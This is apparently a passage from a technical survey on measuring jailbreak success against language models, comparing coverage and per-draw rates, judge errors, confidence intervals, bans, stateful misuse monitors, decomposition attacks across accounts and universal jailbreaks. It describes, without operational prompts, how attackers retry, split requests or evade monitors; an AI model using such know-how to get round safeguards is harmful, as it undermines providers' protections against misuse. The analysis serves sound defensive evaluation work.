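### A ceiling or eventual failure

Including behaviors with a p of zero can matter more than the exact shape of the curve. Suppose again that coverage is 60% at 100 draws. In one case, every behavior can break. In the other, 30% of behaviors have a p of zero, so only 10% of the set can still break. The table applies an exponent of 0.4 to the breakable part in both cases.

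| Draws per behavior | Every behavior breakable | 30% with p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 66.0% |
| 10,000 | 93.7% | 68.4% |
| 100,000 | 97.5% | 69.4% |

In the first case, coverage eventually approaches 100%, and the defense only delays the attacker. In the second, coverage cannot exceed 70%, and further draws soon add almost nothing.

Most of the forecasting formulas above assume the first case. A Beta distribution has no group of behaviors with a per-draw success rate of exactly zero, so SABER's forecast always approaches 100% as N grows. The formula used by Hughes and colleagues and Biroli's model do the same. Because these formulas assume that every behavior will eventually break, their forecasts are not evidence that it will. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their attack may eventually break any request, but say this needs testing at much larger budgets.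 The formula from Halder and colleagues allows a ceiling, because when ν and μ are both zero, the unbroken share stays constant however many draws the attacker makes.

Even 10,000 failed draws can't establish that p is zero, because a behavior with a p of 0.03% has about a 5% chance of yielding no success in that many draws. The design of the defense can provide better evidence. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the WildGuard gate let the fixed encoding through for the same 60 behaviors on every draw, so this attack can't break more than 60 behaviors as long as the gate's verdicts stay the same.

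That ceiling applies only to that attack, since random character changes broke 78 behaviors behind the same gate.

The difference between a very small p and a p of zero matters when a tester extrapolates far beyond the data. None of the forecasting tests described here went beyond 10,000 draws per behavior, so a forecast for a million draws would depend almost entirely on the tester's assumptions about behaviors that had never broken.

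## Judge errors and sampling noise in the two metrics

Both metrics depend on a judge, which can flag a harmless response as a jailbreak (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Even with a perfect judge, a second run of the same test would give slightly different numbers. These errors affect coverage and the per-draw rate very differently.

### How false positives build up

Suppose a defense is perfect, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, each independently of the others. The measured per-draw rate is then 1%, close to the true rate of zero. But the chance that the judge is right on all 100 draws for a behavior is only 36.6% (0.99^100), so measured coverage is 63.4%. Nguyen and colleagues do the same calculation for 50 attempts and get a false coverage of 39.5%. To keep false coverage below 5% at 100 draws, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about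 one harmless response in 2,000.

False negatives work differently. If a judge recognizes a share t of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, a behavior with success probability p appears to have a success probability of

t × p + f × (1 − p)

The table uses a judge that recognizes 80% of real successes and flags 1% of harmless responses.

| True p | Measured p | True coverage, N = 100 | Measured coverage, N = 100 | Flagged responses that are harmful |
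|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98.8% |
| 5% | 4.95% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 80.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.08% | 9.5% | 66.2% | 7.4% |
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 63.4% | 0 |

Missed successes hardly affect coverage when p is high, because the judge usually recognizes other successes for the same behavior. False positives distort coverage most when p is close to zero, so they make strong defenses look much weaker than they are.

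More draws don't improve the last column. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this point about programming. A model can keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests, but repetition doesn't make a wrong program less likely to pass.

The 63.4% figure depends on the errors being independent. If the judge always misreads the responses to one behavior in 100 and is always right on the rest, false coverage stays at 1% for any budget. Errors are also much rarer on some kinds of response than on others. When Zhang and colleagues attacked SAGE with random character changes on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, their judge flagged none of the 20,000 responses, so its error rate on these responses, most of them probably plain refusals, must be tiny. Responses that neither clearly refuse nor clearly help are harder to judge.

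In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four models and had people rate 6,642 of the responses that an automated judge had flagged. Raters judged only 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside this count, but that is the share of harmless responses.) The raters counted partial compliance and incorrect instructions as harmful, so a strict standard doesn't explain the low figure. Beyer and colleagues found 54% to 59% in a similar check, so the share varies a lot between studies.

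Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless responses from this collection, and on average they did little better than guessing. Judges should be more accurate in a normal test, which includes many obvious refusals that they get right. This collection left those out because it contained only responses that had already been flagged once.

In one comparison, the best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. This can lower the rate too much for a behavior with many flagged responses, since the attack succeeds if even one of them is truly harmful. If each flagged response has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful rises to 71% with five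 flagged responses and 92% with ten.

Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per behavior instead of stopping at the first. But requiring several before counting a behavior as broken would miss those that really break only once in 100 draws, and an attacker needs only one success. Having a person read the flagged responses avoids this problem. Adding more automated judges may not help, because on some behaviors nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

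### Four success rates for one experiment

In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can matter. They compare three automated judges and a manual review on the test described earlier, in which Llama 2 7B answered each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally.

| Way of judging | Requests with at least one success |
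|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Model judge | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

With a single answer per request, all three automated methods had given 0%.

Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. Over 100 answers, one unusually worded refusal or one incoherent answer is enough to mark the request as broken. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent answers that merely contained words related to the request.

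The model judge, Qwen3-30B, followed the published scoring instructions of the jailbreak benchmark StrongREJECT, which tell the judge to give the higher score when in doubt. This rule has a limited effect on an average, but coverage depends on the highest of 100 scores, so one generous score can decide the result.

The classifier's 80% isn't directly comparable, because a separate scoring model first picked one answer per request for it to judge.

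The manual figure is one author's subjective judgment, made without a formal standard. It amounts to about 21 requests, compared with 25 for the model judge, and the author mostly agreed with the successes the model judge found. Repetition therefore probably produced real failures on this older model, though Nguyen and colleagues leave open how much of the increase comes from incoherent answers that the judge accepted.

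The size of the error can also depend on the attack. In the main benchmark, attacks that translated the request into a less widely used language had a success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under the model judge. On one target, 31 of 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English. For an attack that placed the request in a fictional story, the success rate was 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the model judge. No single correction would therefore make results from different judges comparable.

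### Two judges on the same responses

Zhang and colleagues had two judges score the same 310,000 responses, from 31 combinations of target, defense and attack. GPT-5-mini, the judge used for their published results, assesses whether a response carries out the harmful task. WildGuard, a safety classifier, checks for harmful content or intent.

The two judges agreed on 87.6% of draws, but they would often agree just because most draws in most tests are failures. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, had a median of only 0.409 (1 is perfect agreement) across the combinations.

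| Target, defense and attack | Per-draw, GPT-5-mini | Per-draw, WildGuard | Coverage, GPT-5-mini | Coverage, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SemanticSmooth, character changes | 1.90% | 18.15% | 41% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SemanticSmooth, character changes | 3.69% | 16.45% | 67% | 98% |
| Gemma, no defense, fixed encoding | 51.73% | 67.39% | 97% | 93% |
| Gemma, SAGE, fixed encoding | 0.22% | 0.32% | 15% | 25% |
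| Qwen, SAGE, fixed encoding | 1.77% | 1.16% | 22% | 12% |

In the first row, SemanticSmooth protects most behaviors under one judge and almost none under the other. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to answers that repeat the harmful request after the defense has paraphrased it. WildGuard counts an answer as harmful if it repeats the harmful intent, even if it gives no help. With 100 draws per behavior, nearly every behavior has at least one such answer.

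WildGuard gave higher coverage than GPT-5-mini in 24 of the 31 combinations, lower coverage in four and the same in three. On undefended Gemma, WildGuard flagged many more draws but four fewer behaviors, so the judges also disagreed about which behaviors were broken. Under SAGE, GPT-5-mini flagged more behaviors for Qwen than for Gemma, while WildGuard flagged more for Gemma.

When Zhang and colleagues rescored undefended Qwen responses with a stronger judge, per-draw success fell from 67.3% to 51.8%, but coverage stayed at 98%. Coverage was saturated, so the stronger judge could reject many of the original successes without lowering it.

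It isn't clear which verdicts are most accurate for repeated attacks. GPT-5-mini agreed fairly well with one human labeler on 100 responses (kappa 0.68), but those responses came from single attempts against other models. A sample of 100 is also too small to detect an error rate of one in 2,000.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) varied the judge's temperature. Repeated verdicts were consistent at temperature 0, but at temperature 1, one attack's success rate fell from 86% to 32% when success required ten "harmful" verdicts in a row.

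Coverage counts a behavior as broken after a single harmful verdict, so random variation in the judge's verdicts can inflate it. If a defense always returns the same borderline response and the judge randomly flags it 5% of the time, the behavior has a 99.4% chance of counting as broken within 100 draws. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 mostly prevents this, though commercial models can still vary. In a test with harmless prompts, Monteuuis and colleagues found that repeated answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0 matched exactly only 58.5% of the time.

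Failed calls to the judge can make a defense look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues warn that HarmBench's evaluation software records these failures as safe responses. They checked that all 10,000 verdicts were present for each of the 31 combinations.

### How useful the successful responses were

A correct verdict doesn't show how much the response would help an attacker. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-mini grade the successful responses under SAGE on three levels. The lowest level is for responses that look like an answer but have no substance, such as a restatement of the task, the middle is for relevant but incomplete material, and the highest is for operationally useful detail.

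| Target | Behaviors broken | With a response at the highest level | Successful draws | Highest level | Middle level | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67 | 24 | 469 | 12.2% | 34.5% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 6 | 316 | 7.0% | 51.6% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 8 | 177 | 20.3% | 40.7% | 39.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15 | 1 | 22 | 13.6% | 63.6% | 22.7% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, counting only operationally useful responses cuts the per-draw rate by 88%, from 4.69% to about 0.57%, but cuts coverage by only 64%, from 67 behaviors to 24. Coverage falls less because one useful response is enough to keep a behavior in the count.

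More than half of Llama's successes were at the lowest level. Some only restated the task, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a human labeler following their instructions would have scored these as safe. The difference between 67 and 24 is therefore partly due to false positives, not just severity.

SAGE doesn't seem to cause the low share of useful responses, since the share was within 3.5 points of the undefended share on the three targets with enough successes to compare. The attack's format may encourage the model to fill in a template without adding much substance. The count of 24 also depends on an automated grader, but that grader had only 469 chances to err on Llama, compared with 10,000 for the original judge.

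### Noise between runs

Zhang and colleagues repeated the fixed-encoding attack on SAGE with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. Per-draw success changed by at most 0.32 percentage points on the four targets. Coverage changed by at most two behaviors on three of them, but on Gemma it fell from 15 behaviors to 8, while per-draw success barely changed (from 0.22% to 0.20%).

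Those rates correspond to about 22 and 20 successes in 10,000 draws. Each success adds 0.01 percentage points to the per-draw rate, regardless of the behavior. The first success on a behavior also adds a full percentage point to coverage, but later successes on that behavior add nothing. The same number of successes can therefore give very different coverage, depending on how they are spread across behaviors. Chance could plausibly explain the drop on Gemma, though the second run also used different hardware.

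If a behavior has a chance c of breaking within the budget, its result (0 or 1) has variance c × (1 − c). This is largest when c is 50%, which corresponds to a p of about 0.7% with a budget of 100 draws. The next table shows the standard deviation when all 100 behaviors have the same p.

| p | Per-draw rate, standard deviation | Expected coverage, N = 100 | Coverage, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
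| 5% | 0.22 points | 99.4% | 0.8 points |
| 0.7% | 0.08 points | 50.5% | 5.0 points |
| 0.01% | 0.01 points | 1.0% | 1.0 point |

A weak defense leaves most behaviors with a p far above 1/N, so they break in every run. A stronger defense brings p close to 1/N, and which behaviors break then varies by chance from run to run. If p falls further, this variation shrinks in absolute terms but becomes as large as coverage itself, and it disappears only when every p is zero.

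### What zero successes can establish

A behavior with no successes in 100 draws may still be fairly easy to break. To find the largest p that remains plausible at the 95% level, set the chance of 100 failures equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

This gives a p of 2.95%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of draws. At that p, an attacker with 1,000 draws would almost certainly succeed.

The limit applies to one behavior at a time. Suppose 85 of 100 behaviors have no successes in 100 draws each. If all 85 had a p of 3%, only about four would have no successes on average, so most must have a much lower p. The test can't identify the exceptions.

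A result of zero for the whole test set is more informative. Character changes failed on all 10,000 draws against SAGE on Gemma, so the same calculation limits the mean p to about 0.03%. Expected coverage of those 100 behaviors within 100 draws is then at most about 3%. Zhang and colleagues give a limit of 3.6% for similar behaviors outside the test set. They treat each behavior as one observation and use a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.

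### Intervals for coverage

The bootstrap intervals that Zhang and colleagues report for coverage tend to be too low, because the simulated draws can remove a behavior's successes but can't add one to a behavior that had none. A behavior with one success in 100 draws has no successes in 36.6% of the simulations, so it drops out of the count in those simulations.

They tested the method on simulated data in which every behavior had a p of 1% and true coverage was 63.4%. A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of datasets, but theirs did so in only 4%. This happened because the method treats the observed success rate as if it were p, the same mistake as in the shortcut estimate described earlier. Its coverage estimates average about 47% here, and the intervals extend roughly ten points on either side, so they usually end below 63.4%.

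The lower ends of the coverage intervals are still useful as cautious estimates, since in the simulation they never exceeded the true coverage. The intervals for per-draw success don't have this bias, because simulated draws have the same average success rate as the original draws.

The earlier intervals for changes in coverage come from the same kind of resampling. Comparing two conditions may cancel some of the bias, but the stated 95% level isn't reliable. This matters little for the rise from 13 to 57 broken behaviors under LlamaGuard-3, but more for SAGE's extra drop on the 70B model, whose interval of 3 to 52 barely excludes zero.

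A sounder interval treats the behavior as the unit of observation. At a budget equal to the number of stored draws, each behavior has either broken or not, so an ordinary interval for a proportion can be used. Monteuuis and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which still works when a rate is close to 0 or 100%. For an observed proportion q among n behaviors, its ends are

[q + z²/(2n) ± z × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

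where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Applied to the results for SAGE under the fixed encoding, it gives noticeably higher ranges than the bootstrap.

| Target | Coverage | Bootstrap interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 51% to 70% | 57% to 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 11% to 27% | 15% to 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 5% to 17% | 9% to 23% |

The second Gemma run has a coverage of 8%, with a Wilson interval of 4% to 15%, which overlaps the first run's interval. These intervals assume that the 100 behaviors are a random sample of the requests of interest.

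Here n must be the number of behaviors, not draws. Monteuuis and colleagues count each prompt-seed combination as a separate observation, which makes the interval too narrow if runs on the same prompt tend to agree. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of automated code checking, avoids this by resampling whole problems with all their results.

The same approach works for jailbreak tests. The tester resamples complete rows of the success table, leaves the counts unchanged, and recalculates coverage each time. This also works for budgets smaller than the number of stored draws. To compare two defenses, the tester resamples both rows for each behavior together.

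Resampling rows fails if no behavior has broken, because every new sample also has a coverage of zero. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), which tests intervals for classifier accuracy, the preferred method adds one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling. For coverage, these would have to be one broken and one unbroken behavior. Adding an artificial success to every row of 100 draws instead, and then simulating new draws, would give a perfect defense a coverage of about 63%.

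The most direct way to measure how much coverage would vary on the same behaviors is to repeat the complete run, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. A tester with 1,000 independent draws per behavior can also split them into ten batches of 100 and compare the ten coverage figures.

None of these intervals accounts for judge errors. For SemanticSmooth on Gemma under character changes, coverage was 41% with one judge (bootstrap interval 25% to 43%) and 99% with the other.

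## When one success is enough for an attacker

Coverage counts a behavior as jailbroken once a single draw succeeds. Zhang and colleagues rely on this criterion when they conclude that a defense leaves a best-of-N attacker "nearly untouched" if it only makes each query less reliable. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* likewise assumes that attackers automate thousands of attempts until one works. Coverage suits an attacker who wants one answer, can retry with almost no effort or expense, and can tell a good response from a bad one. If any of these conditions fails, coverage can greatly overstate what the attacker gains.

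### Caps and bans

If a provider cuts a user off after r draws, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^r, which is coverage at a small budget. When p is 5%, that chance is 23% with a cap of five draws and 99.4% with 100 draws.

A ban ends the attack at a random point. Suppose each draw succeeds with probability p, gets the account banned with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing. Let s be the chance of a success before a ban. A draw that changes nothing puts the attacker back at the start, so

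s = p + (1 − p − q) × s

and solving for s gives

s = p / (p + q)

The table compares these limits with a budget of 100 draws.

| p | 100 draws, no bans | Cap of 5 draws | Ban risk of 10% per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 96.9% | 83.3% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 22.6% | 33.3% |
| 0.5% | 39.4% | 2.5% | 4.8% |

Cutting the per-draw success rate p from 50% to 5% barely affects an attacker with 100 draws, but it removes most of the chance of success under a cap or a ban. A further cut to 0.5% lowers that chance almost tenfold. Lowering p therefore protects against these attacks if the provider can enforce the limit.

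Extra accounts weaken both limits. An attacker with 20 accounts and five draws on each has 100 draws again. Under the ban model, the attacker loses an average of q/p accounts for each success, which is two accounts when p is 5% and 20 when p is 0.5%. Whether those losses stop an attacker depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

A constant q is a simplification. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns and finally bans the user if they continue, so early draws would be safer for the attacker than later ones. The developer also checks users' identities, which makes it harder to return after a ban.

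In that design, a classifier logs every request it blocks, and the logs can lead to a ban. This gives a gate an advantage that neither coverage nor the per-draw rate measures. Each draw that LlamaGuard-3 blocked in the tests described earlier could have counted against the attacker's account. SAGE blocks no draws itself, so a provider would need another way to detect refusals in the target's answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test bans with either defense.

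### Detecting repeated attempts

A provider can also look for repeated attempts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes earlier defenses against attackers who probe a classifier with many similar inputs. One compares the queries from each account, so an attacker can evade it by using several accounts. Flagging queries for similarity alone can also raise false alarms, for example on a series of stills from a security camera.

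In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor for language models that stores up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and asks a model to judge them together. (This is Davis Brown, not the Brown of *Large Language Monkeys*.) They measured the chance that the monitor scored a harmful case higher than a harmless one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. With Llama-3-70B as the classifier, this chance rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. With a smaller classifier trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

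These results are for attackers who split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions, which are harder to spot than ordinary jailbreak prompts. But attackers could still raise the false alarm rate by mixing in harmless queries. The monitor also depends on the provider being able to trace all of a user's queries to one identity.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped that assumption. Their monitor scores each request, groups it with similar requests from all accounts, and has a language model review a group once enough suspicious material builds up. They tested it on cyberattacks split across accounts and hidden among 100 times as many harmless conversations. It caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing a request in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 55% at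 the same false-alarm rate.

An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, so the attacker might have obtained something useful before the refusal. The 1.47% false alarm rate would also produce 14,700 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

The most relevant result for repeated jailbreaks came from a separate exercise in which six people attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months under 1,159 user IDs. Because the attackers reused variants of the same attack, the monitor flagged ordinary jailbreaks more often as related activity built up across sessions, even when the attackers changed IDs. A best-of-N attack would probably produce a similar pattern, but this study did not test one. The monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a determined attacker could still hide some of the evidence.

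*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) argues that a provider needs reliable links between accounts, or some other independent signal or constraint, to protect strongly against retries while refusing few harmless requests.

### Projects that need several answers

Some harmful projects need many answers. If every answer has the same success probability p per draw, collecting m answers takes an average of m/p draws. Ten answers take an average of 200 draws when p is 5% and 2,000 when p is 0.5%. When p varies between answers, the average is the sum of 1/p over all of them, so the hardest answer can account for most of the draws. If p is 5% for nine answers and 0.01% for the tenth, the first nine take an average of 180 draws and the tenth takes 10,000.

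Every part must also be in the breakable set. Suppose a project needs answers to ten requests, each with an independent 67% chance of being breakable, the coverage measured for SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B. The chance that all ten are breakable is 0.67^10, or about 2%. At the undefended model's 95% coverage, it is about 60%. A drop in coverage that looks moderate for single requests can therefore block most ten-part projects.

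The independence assumption probably makes the defense look better than it is. Parts of one project often concern the same subject, so they may be breakable together. If either all of them or none were breakable, the attacker's chance of success would be 67%. An attacker may also be able to find some parts elsewhere, and if any seven of the ten answers were enough, the chance would be 57% even with independent parts.

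The safety case by Clymer and colleagues treats misuse as a project of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level. In their example, a red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time each tester spent getting past the safeguards. The main test adds time to a tester's score for each ban they would have received, instead of banning them. A second red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks.

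The developer then estimates how the delay affects the chance of causing harm. Suppose a project needs r requests and an attacker would make Q of them per day if the model had no safeguards. The requests would take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for all r requests takes a further E(r) days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after

r/Q + E(r)

days. For example, 100 requests at five per day take 20 days. If the safeguards cost half a day per request, the total becomes 70 days. The model compares this with estimates of how long attackers are willing to keep trying.

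Per-draw success feeds directly into E(r). If a draw takes time t and replacing a banned account takes time b, the average time per success is

(t + q × b) / p

If each draw takes one minute and carries a 10% risk of a ban, and replacing a banned account takes two hours, then each success takes the attacker an average of about 4.3 hours at a p of 5% and 43 hours at 0.5%. With 1,000 draws per request, coverage would be over 99% in both cases, so it would not show this tenfold difference in the attacker's work. The formula applies only to breakable requests.

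Clymer and colleagues say theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say this kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause serious harm, which is the situation coverage describes best.

A universal jailbreak removes most of the protection that a long project offers. Clymer and colleagues define it as a way of rewriting any question, either automatically or with trivial human effort, so that the model answers as it would without restrictions. The attacker only has to find it once, and each further request then takes little effort. In one of their simulations, risk crossed the acceptable level three months after such a jailbreak appeared, so a fix within one month would have come in time. That margin depends on the simulation's invented parameters and on the project being long.

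*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack close to this definition against Anthropic's deployed classifiers. A single automated search produced 135 pieces of text to add to a request. On 25 harmful biology prompts, 92% to 100% of requests with this text got past the classifier, depending on the model. These percentages don't measure how many answers were useful. With an attack this reliable, the main obstacle is the effort of the search, which neither coverage nor the per-draw rate includes.

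An attacker can also avoid the need for jailbreaks by splitting up the project. In the 2025 study by Brown and colleagues, GPT-5 answered about 1% of a set of harmful biology questions when asked them directly. When a weaker model divided them into harmless-looking questions, GPT-5 answered 48.3% of those. The weaker model then combined the answers and got 45% to 51% of the original multiple-choice questions right, compared with 19% for the best ordinary jailbreak. Coverage of the original requests is a poor measure of the risk from this attacker, who never sends them to the protected model.

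### Answers the attacker can't check

An attacker who can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one can't make full use of coverage. Suppose 5% of draws produce an answer and 30% of those answers are correct. After 100 draws, the attacker has about five answers, and the chance that at least one is correct is 78%. An attacker who can check the answers will therefore succeed 78% of the time, while one who picks an answer at random will be right only about 30% of the time, and more draws won't raise that figure.

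An attacker can check a program by running it, but testing a chemical procedure takes materials and skill, and a mistake may be dangerous. The attacker could also choose the most common answer, but this helps only if the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how often jailbroken answers are correct. Harmful requests rarely have an answer that researchers can easily check, so they made models refuse mathematics or biology questions and then used eight types of jailbreak to get answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

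(original accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / original accuracy

The accuracy figures count only responses that gave an answer, so refusals don't affect them. Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its accuracy on school mathematics under an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, which would leave about 8% of answers correct. An attack that fills the prompt with example dialogues reduced accuracy very little.

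How often an attack got an answer had no clear link to how accurate the answers were. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, two attacks got answers in over 99% of cases, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Wrong answers could also look convincing. One jailbroken model explained its calculation in detail and gave a difference of 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20.

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for Claude models, using 28 jailbreaks and five biology benchmarks.

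| Model | Average share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.7% |

The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the request, and the more capable Claude models could decode requests that Haiku could not. The largest losses in the earlier study came from rewriting. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and reported the best one, which an attacker without an answer key might not find.

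The losses were larger on questions that need more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the Claude models on the benchmark with the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one with the least. In an early test on a task with several steps, the loss was 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. But Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under the automated search described above. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on lost accuracy in a safety case, which seems right because the loss varies so much between attacks and is so small for the strongest one.

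How much a given loss matters depends on whether the attacker can check answers. If a third of correct answers become wrong at random, an attacker who can check needs about 1.5 times as many draws but loses nothing else. For an attacker who can't check, the errors build up over a project. A 7.7% loss on each of ten independent answers reduces the chance that all ten are correct to 45% of its original value, while a 2% loss reduces it to 82%.

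### When every attempt has to work

Monteuuis and colleagues use a rule that is the reverse of coverage. They count a prompt as a success only if all k trials succeed. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

p^k

which falls as k grows, while 1 − (1 − p)^N rises with N.

| p | All 10 trials succeed | At least one of 10 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | over 99.9% |
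| 90% | 34.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 5% | under 0.01% | 40.1% |

With one trial, both measures equal the per-draw rate. With more trials, the all-trials rate approaches the share of behaviors with a p of exactly 1, not the size of the breakable set. In the hypothetical example, after ten trials this rate is practically zero for defense A, where every behavior has a p of 5%, but still 5% for defense B, where five behaviors always break.

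In the main tests by Monteuuis and colleagues, the trials were repeated verdicts from a judge. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. The drop came from randomness in the judge's verdicts, so it doesn't measure how often the same prompt would work on the target again. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the paper describes the test set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

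The rule can also apply to repeated responses from the target. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that a prompt that works every time is more dangerous than one that worked once by chance. This is true if the attacker shares the prompt with people who will each try it once, or builds it into a tool that must not fail. But a prompt that works one time in ten is almost as useful to someone who wants one answer and can retry freely.

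The table matches each kind of attacker to the number that describes them best.

| Attacker | Most relevant number |
|---|---|
| Wants one answer, can retry cheaply and can check it | Coverage at the largest budget the attacker can afford |
| Gets one try at each request | Per-draw success rate |
| Has a cap of r draws | Coverage at a budget of r |
| Risks a ban on each draw | p/(p + q) for each behavior, and the number of accounts available |
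| Needs m specific answers | Chance that all m are breakable, and the sum of 1/p over them |
| Has a universal jailbreak | Cost of finding it, and the accuracy of the answers |
| Can't tell which answers are correct | Share of the answers obtained that are correct |
| Needs the same prompt to work every time | Share of prompts that succeed in all k trials on the target |

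## How results are reported and what a full report contains

Published tests usually give one attack success rate, and readers have to check the methods or the code to see how the researchers calculated it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), a study of 19 attacks and 15 defenses, lists three definitions from earlier work and adds a fourth. Two of these definitions involve variants, or different versions of one attack, such as several templates for the same trick.

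| Luo and Han's name | A behavior's score | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| ASR_avg | Share of its N draws that succeed | Per-draw success rate |
| ASR@N | 1 if any of N draws succeeds | Coverage at N |
| ASR_ensemble | 1 if any of V variants succeeds | Coverage over variants |
| ASR@max_q | 1 if any draw of any variant succeeds within a fixed number of queries | Coverage over draws and variants together |

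In each case, the ASR is the average score over all behaviors. The fourth definition is

ASR@max_q = (1/|D|) × Σ_d max_(n,v) I(d, n, v)

where D is the set of behaviors and I(d, n, v) is the judge's verdict, 0 or 1, on draw n of variant v at behavior d. With a budget of 36 queries, an attack with one variant gets 36 draws of it, while an attack with four variants gets nine draws of each. An attack therefore gains no extra attempts just by having more versions.

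Luo and Han also sent 100 harmful requests in plain wording, with the same budgets as the attacks. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

| Target | 5 draws | 15 draws | 36 draws | 80 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% |

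The baseline of repeated plain requests shows how much an attack adds to simple repetition, and some attacks add nothing. Three attacks that give the model a fictional persona each broke at most one behavior on GPT-4o and on Claude Sonnet 4, fewer than the plain requests did with the same five draws.

The budget is the same within each group of similar attacks but ranges from 5 to 80 across groups, so rates from different groups aren't comparable. Luo and Han also judge defenses by memory use and by how well the model still answers normal questions, but ASR@max_q is their only measure of attack success. A defense that makes every attack ten times slower could therefore get no credit for the slowdown if the attacks still succeed within the budget.

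### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability and set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Comparing coverage at 392 draws with a single-draw rate fails this condition, much as comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would. In the example from the first section, a fairer test would also have given the older attack 392 attempts, taken from the 500 candidate prompts its search had already produced.

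The second condition, measurement validity, is that each ASR must measure its probability accurately. This can fail when the test requests aren't clearly harmful, because a model that answers them gets a higher ASR without being less safe. One widely cited test set has ten "harmful" requests about political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

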